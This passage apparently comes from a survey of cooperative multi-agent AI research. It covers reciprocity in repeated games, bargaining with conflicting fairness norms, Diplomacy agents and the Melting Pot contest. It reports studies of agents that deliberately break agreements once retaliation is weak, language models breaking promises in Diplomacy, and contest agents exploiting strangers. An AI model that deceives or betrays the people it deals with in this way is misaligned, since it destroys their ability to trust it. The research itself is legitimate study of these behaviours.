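Further experiments support Baker's explanation. When both agents received the same noisy information, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up always defecting. When their information differed but had the same noise level, they learned to cooperate, though they often kept cooperating with a constant defector. Baker also found it crucial to let agents sometimes play against earlier versions of one another, which they did 10% of the time. The method did less well with reputation. In a three-player version, an agent first built a record of play with one partner and then met both that partner and a constant defector. It cooperated more with the familiar partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly.

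Baker's test partners were simpler than Melting Pot's, and comparing a policy's behavior against a constant cooperator and a constant defector is a lenient test. In one analysis, he counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator. The prober above would qualify, because it defects ten times against the constant defector and nine times against the constant cooperator. It would fail his self-play test, though, because two probers both defect in round one, respond to each other as constant defectors and never cooperate.

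## Bargaining games: flexible agents and stubborn partners

Two companies negotiating a price may both want a deal but disagree about which deal is fair. The prisoner's dilemma is different, because an agent has to decide whether to cooperate but there is little doubt about what cooperating means. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied what happens when separately trained agents meet in games where such disagreements can arise, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021).

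They define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Their main example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Melting Pot's version is symmetric, so the players could choose between the equilibria fairly with a coin toss that both can see, but the asymmetric version has no such obvious solution. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

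| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best outcome for the pair depends on the welfare function, a rule that scores an outcome for the players as a group. Three common welfare functions each give a different best outcome.

| Welfare function | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Fair coin toss between the two |
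|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum of payoffs) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (lower payoff) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (product of payoffs) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

All three welfare functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. Impartiality rules out some demands. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher, although player 2 would prefer it. But in the asymmetric game, each player can defend its favorite outcome with an impartial welfare function. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have trained their agents on incompatible welfare functions. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because the usual welfare functions all rank mutual cooperation highest.

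### Separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues compared two ordinary social dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, with two asymmetric bargaining games. These were the repeated version of the game above and a variant of Coins in which a "cooperation" coin and a "disagreement" coin appear together. Both players must step on the cooperation coin at the same time to collect it, and only the player of the matching color can collect the disagreement coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but favors one player. Payoffs are more equal if the other player sometimes takes its disagreement coin.

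They used two learning methods, LOLA and approximate Markov tit-for-tat. LOLA is an opponent-shaping method in which a learner accounts for how its own update will affect its partner's learning. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is Lerer and Peysakhovich's extension of tit-for-tat, with a cooperative policy trained on a chosen welfare function. The welfare function was either utilitarian or inequity-averse. The inequity-averse function subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards and favors Stravinsky in the matrix game.

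Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the two social dilemmas. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs per round for the matrix game from 40 training runs.

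| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, trained together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

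LOLA is trained without a welfare function, yet its training runs converged to different outcomes: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. Agents from different runs therefore earned only about half as much together as they did in self-play. The gap between self-play and cross-play is informative here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because a mismatch lowers both players' payoffs.

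The results for agents that share a welfare function may be slightly too favorable. In the matrix game, utilitarian training sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those agents. A developer who did not check for this could deploy an agent that follows an unintended norm.

### Tit-for-tat with more than one norm

The original version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat determines whether to punish a partner by simulating the rest of the game twice, once from the partner's actual move and once from the move the cooperative policy would select, and comparing the partner's rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. They noted that without this assumption the players would also have to agree on a split, but they did not address that problem.

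In the matrix game, suppose player 1 keeps choosing Bach and player 2 keeps choosing Stravinsky. Player 2 earns 0 when it could have earned 1 by choosing Bach, so player 1 judges that player 2 has gained nothing and deserves no punishment. Player 2 reaches the same conclusion about player 1. Neither has a rule for changing its own choice, so both earn nothing for the rest of the game.

In the Coins variant, the agents can make the opposite mistake and punish a partner for following a different norm. A utilitarian and an inequity-averse agent scored 0.12 under one assignment of welfare functions to players and 0.92 under the other, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the welfare functions. A plausible reason is that each agent followed the norm that favored it in the low-scoring assignment, but was more generous than its partner required in the high-scoring one.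 Generosity doesn't help in the matrix game, because two players who each choose the other's favorite composer still fail to match.

Stastny and colleagues' solution gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. It works as follows:

1. Before meeting its partner, the agent learns a cooperative policy for each welfare function in the set, along with a punishment policy.
2. It picks one welfare function and plays the corresponding cooperative policy.
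3. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its set and does not punish.
4. If the partner is defecting instead, the agent punishes it as before, then returns to cooperation.

An agent with two norms in its set has an even chance of matching a one-norm partner each time it picks again, and it stops picking once they match. In the matrix game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no norm. In the bad pairing in Coins, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent accepted both norms, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent did. These scores count success by either norm, so they don't show which player got the better deal.

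The method relies on strong assumptions. A person has to list the norms in advance, and each agent has to know its partner's reward function, which real negotiators often have reason to hide.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent stops searching when it reaches a norm that its partner accepts, so if the partner accepts only one norm, the agent always ends up following it. The working draft illustrates this with a simpler procedure, in which the agents announce the norms they accept and then follow one drawn at random from those they share. These are the payoffs when each player either insists on its favorite norm or accepts both.

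| | Player 2 insists on the egalitarian norm | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on the utilitarian norm | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of chicken in which insisting corresponds to defecting. Two flexible players do reasonably well, but either could gain by becoming stubborn. When the players have no conflict of interest and only need to make the same choice, a player loses nothing by accepting either option.

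The draft quotes a similar case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer whose board has authorized $16,000 "but not a cent more" wins the negotiation if the seller knows about the limit, unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

"Exploitable" has a different sense here from the one in the first section. In the matrix game, player 1 can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by choosing Bach at random a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. Flexible agents earn more than these guarantees with stubborn partners, 2 as player 1 and 1 as player 2, but they miss out on a better share of the gains. Stubborn agents fall below their guarantees when they meet each other, because both earn 0.

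Stastny and colleagues support the trade-off mostly with examples and this one family of algorithms, but an appendix adds a general argument. Suppose the utilitarian and egalitarian policies each form an equilibrium when both players use them. If player 1 follows the utilitarian policy and player 2 the egalitarian one, player 1 can earn at most 2, since otherwise it would have a reason to leave the egalitarian equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can earn at most 1. A more accommodating player 1 could let an insistent player 2 earn 2, but then player 2 would have a reason to insist, and the utilitarian policies would no longer form an equilibrium. The appendix also proves that some equilibrium policies do far worse than these limits, because each player treats the other's norm as a violation and punishes it forever.

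### Learners and commitment

Other theory suggests that the problem extends well beyond tit-for-tat. Over time, a no-regret learner does about as well as any single action would have done against the same sequence of partner moves. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a strategic player facing such a learner can secure at least its Stackelberg value, the amount it would earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner choose the best reply.

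In the asymmetric game, player 1's Stackelberg value is 4, because the best reply to a commitment to Bach is Bach, and player 2's is 2. A stubborn player can therefore get essentially its favorite outcome from any no-regret learner, even one that has no concept of norms. This result applies to a single learner, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners in which the strategic player earns less than its Stackelberg value. In other games, some learners can concede more than the Stackelberg value. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), no-swap-regret learners, which meet a stricter standard, limit the strategic player to roughly its Stackelberg value, while learners that follow average past payoffs may not.

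### Limits on learning to cooperate with strangers

Even without a conflict of interest, no learner can cooperate reliably with every possible partner. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) consider an agent that knows the payoffs of a repeated game but not its partner's strategy. They compare the agent's long-run average payoff with what it would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start, given how the partner would have responded.

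Unforgiving partners make some loss unavoidable. Suppose one partner lets the agent earn 2 a round as long as the agent chooses action A, and another does the same for action B. After a single wrong choice, either partner limits the agent to 1 a round forever. An agent that doesn't know which partner it has can only guess, so it earns 1.5 a round on average.

Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out such grudges by requiring that each fixed action eventually lead to the same average payoff whatever happened earlier, so the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Even so, they prove that in a game with N actions that pays 1 when the players match and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm has some forgiving partner with whom it falls short by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round. That bound is 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

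The proof constructs a partner based on the agent's algorithm. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, and from then on matches only the action the agent was least likely to choose. If the agent never stops exploring, the partner plays at random for longer than the agent is likely to stay with any action and would start matching only after that, so the agent keeps switching actions too early to discover the matching. Algorithms that sometimes settle and sometimes keep exploring fail against at least one of these partners.

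Such a partner has to know the agent's algorithm and use that knowledge to block a goal the two are supposed to share. For some algorithms, no computer program could carry out the partner's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learner could succeed with every partner that a program can implement. Their proof also uses a pure coordination game, so it shows a separate reason that learning about a stranger can fail and doesn't establish Stastny and colleagues' trade-off.

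Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, consider a population of more reasonable partners. Each is a no-regret learner with private payoffs, and any two do well together. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) had left open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with all such partners. Loftin and colleagues show that it isn't guaranteed to do so without information about the particular population, because the members may open with an arbitrary signal, much like TF1's handshake, and play cautiously with anyone who gets it wrong.

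The proposed remedy is to let the agent observe members playing one another. The agent imitates them until play is close to an efficient equilibrium, then commits to that strategy. A no-regret partner will either go along with it or switch to something better for itself. This needs far less data than imitating members for the whole game.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It compares the partner's payoff with that of the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner, where "efficient" means only that no other equilibrium of the single-round game is better for both players. In the asymmetric game, an agent that always makes player 2 accept Bach meets this standard. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also meets the standard, since it is the only equilibrium of a single round.

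Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) ask in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* which restrictions make learning possible. Their measure of regret also accounts for the partner's responses, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to the length of the game. They slow this growth by limiting how much the players' strategies depend on the distant past and how quickly the strategies used for comparison can change. One of their algorithms also requires partners to change slowly. But a partner that always chooses Bach meets the conditions on partners, and the lowest-regret response to it is still to choose Bach.

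### What a training pool would have to teach

None of Stastny and colleagues' agents trained with a varied pool of partners. Such a pool would need both partners that follow different norms and real defectors, so that an agent could learn to tell the two apart. It would also need a suitable balance of flexible and stubborn partners.

Suppose a share f of the pool accepts either norm and the rest insist on the one they prefer, with the payoffs in the table above. As player 1, an agent that always insists earns 4f on average, and one that accepts either norm earns 3f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + f. Insisting earns more when f exceeds 2/3, and the threshold is the same for player 2. A pool in which more than two-thirds of partners accept either norm would therefore train an agent to insist, and that agent would earn nothing with a stranger who also insists.

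In a long game, a selfish agent could do better still by insisting at first and giving way only if its partner doesn't. Like the prober in the prisoner's dilemma, it would take advantage of flexible partners and adjust to firm ones. Two such agents could waste many rounds waiting for each other to yield.

Training co-players with different random seeds may not produce enough variety in norms. It did for LOLA in the matrix game, but in the Coins variant most LOLA agents settled on roughly egalitarian outcomes. An agent trained only with them would have little experience with partners that favor a different split.

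## Diplomacy: from self-play to human opponents

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players in which those who agree can divide up what the others lose, whereas in the bargaining games two agents that failed to agree both lost. Each player commands a European power on the eve of the First World War and starts with three or four units. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. All players submit their orders at the same time. They can order a unit to hold its position, move, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Support lets a unit overcome resistance, so two allies can take territory that neither could take alone. Alliances are not binding, and only one player can win outright.

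If the game ends in a draw, a common rule gives each player the square of its number of centers, divided by the sum of all players' squares. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%. The example below starts from a nearly even board. Two players ally and take two centers each from a third, and then one ally takes three from the other.

| | First ally | Second ally | Victim | Three bystanders, each | Fourth bystander |
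|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 centers, 15.1% | 5, 15.1% | 5, 15.1% | 5, 15.1% | 4, 9.6% |
| After the joint attack | 7, 25.8% | 7, 25.8% | 1, 0.5% | 5, 13.2% | 4, 8.4% |
| After the betrayal | 10, 48.1% | 4, 7.7% | 1, 0.5% | 5, 12.0% | 4, 7.7% |

The players' total reward in Diplomacy never changes, so allies profit only at the expense of the others. In the example, even the bystanders lose, although nobody attacked them. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the players gain nothing if they all cooperate, so prosocial training across all seven would be useless.

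### Strong against one opponent, weak among six

Most of the research uses "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and can signal only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any records of human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so one neural network generates a short list for each player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA uses these to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium for the current turn, plays its own strategy from that equilibrium, and trains both networks on the outcome. It also tries small changes to the listed orders to find good moves that the first network missed.

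They first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. Five strong players, including the top-ranked one on a Diplomacy website, could practice against DORA as much as they liked before the 26 games that counted. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Even so, an agent trained to beat DORA won 90.5% of its games, a result similar to the one Timbers and colleagues found in poker.

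In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game value against any opponent, so an agent can learn one without knowing how its opponent plays. Diplomacy has seven players, so this guarantee doesn't hold. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by placing one agent among six copies of another. The agents included DipNet, which imitates human players; SearchBot, which adds planning to a model of human play; and an agent that started with networks trained on human games and continued training through self-play.

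| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six self-play agents with a human start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Self-play with a human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below the 14.3% average among SearchBots, but a SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. DORA scored above average among DipNets, though a plain imitation model with DORA's newer network design did equally well there, at 23.4%. Two DORAs trained from different random seeds each scored below average among six copies of the other, at 7.5% and 3.2%.

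The researchers attribute this to the seven-player game's many incompatible equilibria. Two players who attack a third have to coordinate on which unit attacks and which supports, and a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. As in the ten-lever game, either arrangement works if both players expect it, but in Diplomacy a mismatch benefits their rivals.

Self-play scores can't reveal this problem because seven copies of any agent average exactly 14.3%. Results with the agent in the majority can also be misleading. Six DORAs easily shut out one SearchBot, even though a SearchBot would outscore a DORA in a game with six SearchBots and one DORA.

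Starting from human play helped, but further self-play gradually undid the benefit. Playing among SearchBots, the agent in the last row scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. To limit this drift, Bakhtin and colleagues had kept using the original human-trained network to suggest the moves in training games. When they trained that network further as well, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5% instead of 34.3%.

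Mismatched conventions are probably not DORA's only weakness. An earlier version trained without the search for new moves scored 3.5% among SearchBots, and brief extra training with the search raised its score to 8.0%. Better tactics evidently helped even with unfamiliar co-players.

### Pulling the planner towards human play

The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent called Diplodocus that stays closer to human play throughout. It learns by self-play as DORA does, but on each turn its planner gives every player the following objective:

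expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is a fixed model that imitates people, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π departs from τ. λ sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards human play. After many steps of planning, the probability of a move is roughly proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where τ is the probability that a person would choose the move and Q is the move's estimated value.

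Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B would raise the expected score by 0.01. The planner chooses B 22% of the time with λ = 0.1, 40% of the time with λ = 0.01, and almost always with λ = 0.0001. If the moves are equally good, it keeps the human split at all three values of λ. The pull toward human play therefore matters most when several conventions would work equally well, because self-play without human data then settles on one arbitrarily.

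Diplodocus draws a new λ for each player at every planning step, so it doesn't treat all opponents as equally close to the imitation model. In test games, it draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, which prepares it both for players who follow human habits closely and for players who focus more on their score. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so the move is close to a best response to this mixture. On the first turn, it uses larger values of λ for every player, including itself, so that its openings look more human.

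This resembles population training, but it varies a single number instead of training a pool of separate partners. The simulated players differ in how strictly they maximize their own scores. Unlike the partners with varied social preferences, they give no weight to other players' scores.

### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with values of 0.01 and 0.1. They compared both with DORA and with BRBot, which learns a best response to the imitation model alone, much like behavioral cloning play in Overcooked. The margins in the table are one standard error.

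| Agent | Average score among other programs | Average score among six people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The programs in the first test were all based on human data, and five of the eight used the same kind of planning as Diplodocus. Because these programs were fairly similar to Diplodocus, the tournament with people is a better test of how the agents play against unfamiliar opponents.

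The tournament had 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, and 200 games. Each agent played 50 games, each time as the only agent against six people. The participants knew that one player was a program but not which one, and they earned an hourly wage so that they had less reason to collude. The ranking covers the 43 players, both humans and agents, who played at least five games, and it adjusts for their opponents' strength and the powers they played.

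Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every participant who played more than two games. The researchers warn that the error margins are too large to show that it beats the best humans, or even that it clearly beats BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The results do support the weaker claim that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level among people it has never met. DORA, which was trained by self-play without human data, scored close to average, so this training made it able to compete with people but gave it no advantage over them.

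Diplodocus did well with strangers partly because its imitation model was trained on records of human games. The people in the tournament, recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website, probably played in similar ways to the people in those records. There is no obvious way to apply the method to strangers when no such records exist.

The scores also don't show whether Diplodocus succeeded through loyal alliances or well-timed betrayals. The only evidence on this point comes from three expert players, who each reviewed seven games per agent without knowing which agent was which. All three named one of the Diplodocus versions as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. On the details, they disagreed sharply:

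| Agent | First expert on its cooperation | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Low | Very strong, but sometimes fought everyone | Good |
| Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| BRBot | Able to cooperate, but signaled too much | Poor | Poor |
| DORA | Tried, but misjudged people | Poor | Middling to poor |

The first expert could predict what would make Diplodocus-Low change alliances and thought a partner might exploit that. The third complained that Diplodocus-High often kept trying to ally with a player who was attacking it. The first also noticed that DORA didn't account for vindictiveness and repeatedly played as if a neighbor wouldn't attack. An agent trained only with copies of itself would have had little exposure to people who hold grudges. The games were anonymous, so a player who betrayed someone didn't carry that reputation into the next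 game.

### When agents can make and break agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied betrayal directly by adding formal agreements to the game. They took existing no-press agents, trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning, and gave them two negotiation protocols. In the first, two players can agree not to attack each other on the coming turn. In the second, they agree on the exact moves that both will make. An agent simulates the next turn with and without a deal. Under the second protocol, it looks for deals with a high product of the two players' gains, following the Nash welfare function from the previous section.

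When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often as agents that didn't negotiate, and those that negotiated exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners.

The researchers then let some agents break agreements. A "conditional deviator" makes deals like any other negotiator, calculates its best move assuming its partner will keep the deal, and breaks the deal whenever doing so looks more advantageous. Deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators that always kept their agreements.

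Two defenses reduced this advantage. Some agents stopped making deals with anyone who had broken one. Others, the sanctioning agents, went further and tried to hurt the deviator for the rest of the game by maximizing V − W instead of V, where V is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and W is the deviator's. When most agents were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did. Sanctioning agents negotiate as usual with anyone who keeps agreements, so they retain the benefits of negotiating.

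Kramár and colleagues built a more careful deviator that keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is small enough. They tuned both thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six sanctioning agents.

| Tuned deviator among six sanctioning agents | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
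| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator waited to betray until retaliation would be weak, and it may already have been winning by then, so the last row doesn't prove that betrayal caused the wins. The timing fits the earlier analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defection becomes more attractive as fewer rounds remain for retaliation.

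The threat of punishment makes this deviator almost completely honest, but its honesty depends on its co-players. The conditional deviators had shown that an agent benefits from frequent betrayal when the other negotiators never punish it. An agent that tries to hurt a deviator also gives up some of its own chance of winning, so it might do better by leaving the punishment to others. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium.

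These experiments leave out much of the difficulty of dealing with strangers. All the agents used the same underlying networks and the same protocol, so agreements had a fixed meaning and an agent could check exactly whether a partner had kept one. The researchers also wrote the sanctioning rule themselves. The study shows that punishment can protect cooperative agents in a complicated game, but it doesn't show that training with varied partners would teach agents to punish.

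### Talking to people

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate freely in private. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that these talks are not binding, so building long-term trust can be critical to success. Cicero, an agent that combines strategic planning with a language model, negotiates in plain English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

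In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much of this success came from negotiation. In two dozen new games with people, Cicero won nearly every time. But the human players could reliably tell that it was a program, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were.

In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played one another, and only three of them could send messages. These were either normal messages, messages restricted to game moves, or random messages from old games. The restricted messages worked best, but they gained only about 0.2 supply centers more than random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers. The copies may have needed little discussion because they already planned alike, so this test doesn't show how much Cicero's messages matter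 with people. It does suggest that Cicero can win without being especially good at building alliances.

More recent work tests general-purpose language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had models play France in eight games each, while another model identified the promises they made. In this preliminary analysis, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The tuned deviator of Kramár and colleagues broke only 0.2% to 0.3% of its agreements, but it could make only precise agreements for the next turn, and its partners were certain to punish it for breaking them. Promises in conversation are vaguer, and players can break them without meaning to deceive anyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who also count broken commitments, note that some are honest mistakes and that others happen when a player changes plans without telling its ally.

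## Two contests scored with hidden co-players

The researchers who built most of the agents described so far also tested them. In 2023 and 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities ran two public contests for agents built by outside teams. The organizers hid the co-players that the agents would face in the final test.

The first contest used Melting Pot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page informally defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its own goals in ways that also raise social welfare, with many kinds of partners and in many environments. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the design and the results. Teams had to submit agents for four games:

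| Game | Players | What the players do | Public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" items, then confront another player | 6 |
| Clean Up | 7 | Clean a river so that apples grow, or eat the apples | 9 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries; the most common color ripens faster, but players have different favorites | 3 |
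| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Start in separate rooms, claim walls for reward, and can remove one another for good | 4 |

Teams could study the code of the 22 public scenarios. The final test used 51 held-out scenarios of the same general kinds, with different numbers and mixtures of unfamiliar co-players. These were only partly secret, because teams received scores on 12 of them during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response.

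For the final evaluation, each of 23 teams chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and its best one counted. The organizers ranked teams by the average return of their focal agents, on a scale where 1 equals the best baseline from the Melting Pot 2.0 study. Eight teams scored above 1.

The definition of cooperative intelligence mentions social welfare, but the ranking used focal return alone. The organizers tried to address this by choosing scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting welfare, but an agent could often reach them without promoting anyone else's welfare. In one public scenario, for example, focal agents visit a Territory population that does nothing, and an agent that pursues only a high return will take that population's walls.

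### What the leading teams built

The winning team, Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules and no learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules, which are most elaborate in Territory. Each focal agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and it treats any neighbor that doesn't do the same as a stranger. Two focal agents that come into view of each other later fire the beam to identify themselves. Each has only eight other players to identify itself to, so the agents also treat any player that fires it more than eight times as a stranger. They then try to get strangers within range, stay out of the strangers' range, and take advantage of the delay after a stranger fires.

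This serves the same purpose as TF1's handshake, but a programmer designed it. In Clean Up, the winner's agents line up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the rest eat apples. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents don't try to recognize one another. They prefer defect items and pick up cooperate items only when they can see no others.

Another team, monkey_king, also wrote rules by hand. Its Clean Up agents line up by the river, count their teammates and divide up the work. If there are four or more, one cleans, one cleans when necessary and the others eat. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agent cooperates until others have defected against it five times, then always defects. This rule is closer to conditional cooperation than the winner's is, but it retaliates much more slowly than tit-for-tat. In Territory, its agent first defends its own room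 and becomes more aggressive over time. After step 200, it breaks into a neighboring room if most of the walls there are unclaimed.

Three other leading teams used reinforcement learning:

| Team | Method | Partners during training |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | None |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | None |
| rookie | Learning from the group's total reward, plus hand-written rules | Its own group, with some simple extra players |
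| Tess-v1 | Learning from rewards tailored to each game | Its own group, random players and idle players |
| MeltingTeam | Learning from tailored and partly shared rewards | Its own group and idle players |

The rookie team combined learning with hand-coded signals. In Territory, its agents first colored the walls in the middle of each side of their room so they could recognize one another before encroaching on other players' land. In Allelopathic Harvest, they were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular color, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and found out only on the last day.

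None of these five teams trained its final agents with a broad pool of competent partners. MeltingTeam tried to, by adding bots from the public scenarios, but it saw no significant benefit, and technical difficulties made training slow. It also tried switching scenarios between episodes, which made learning unstable because the rewards varied so much in size. The contest therefore provides little evidence for or against population training, and better evidence of what designers aim for when only focal returns count. MeltingTeam thought the ideal prisoner's dilemma agent would cooperate with its own group and defect against everyone else, but it settled for training agents purely to cooperate because the images on screen made it hard to tell the two groups apart.

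Tess-v1's training suggests that learning agents need to train with outsiders before they will treat outsiders differently. The team rewarded its Allelopathic Harvest agents for planting red berries and for attacking players who planted other colors. After some self-play, everyone planted red, and the agents forgot the value of attacking. The team then filled half the places, and later three quarters, with random players so that there was always someone to attack. Because a varied pool includes strangers, it could teach an agent to be hostile to them as easily as it could teach it to cooperate with them. TF1 developed its handshake in such a mixture of its own copies and outsiders.

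### High returns at the strangers' expense

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. The problem was worse with hand-written rules than with learned policies. In videos of the games, focal agents coordinated within their own group, often to the detriment of others. In one Territory game, two focal agents removed the only stranger from the game and then shared the land peacefully. The winner's rules for Territory would produce this behavior.

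A Clean Up game from the appendix is less violent. The background players were reciprocators, who clean the river if a focal agent starts cleaning it. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the reciprocators to start cleaning, and then went to eat apples. According to the appendix, this isn't necessarily antisocial, since the river gets cleaned and everyone can eat. But the background players end up doing the unpleasant job because they were willing to reciprocate.

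The organizers drew three lessons. First, they had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered that people might write rules to do so. Second, they should have ranked the teams on each game separately. The top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others. The held-out scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones. Third, they should have used several measures of social welfare, which would have penalized antisocial behavior.

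### How hostility can win

A simplified version of the eight-player prisoner's dilemma shows why a team might want its agents to defect against all strangers. Every pair of players plays ten rounds with the Axelrod payoffs. A "recognizer" identifies members of its own group without error and without losing any payoff, cooperates with them, and defects against everyone else. Each cell below gives the focal agents' average payoff per round, with the strangers' average in brackets.

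| Focal agents | Six, with two cooperators | Six, with two defectors | One, with seven cooperators | One, with seven tit-for-tat players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 (3) | 2.14 (4.43) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2.79 (3.36) |
| Always-defect | 2.14 (0.43) | 1 (1) | 5 (2.57) | 1.4 (2.7) | 2.39 (1.68) |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 (3) | 2.4 (1.34) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2.85 (2.59) |
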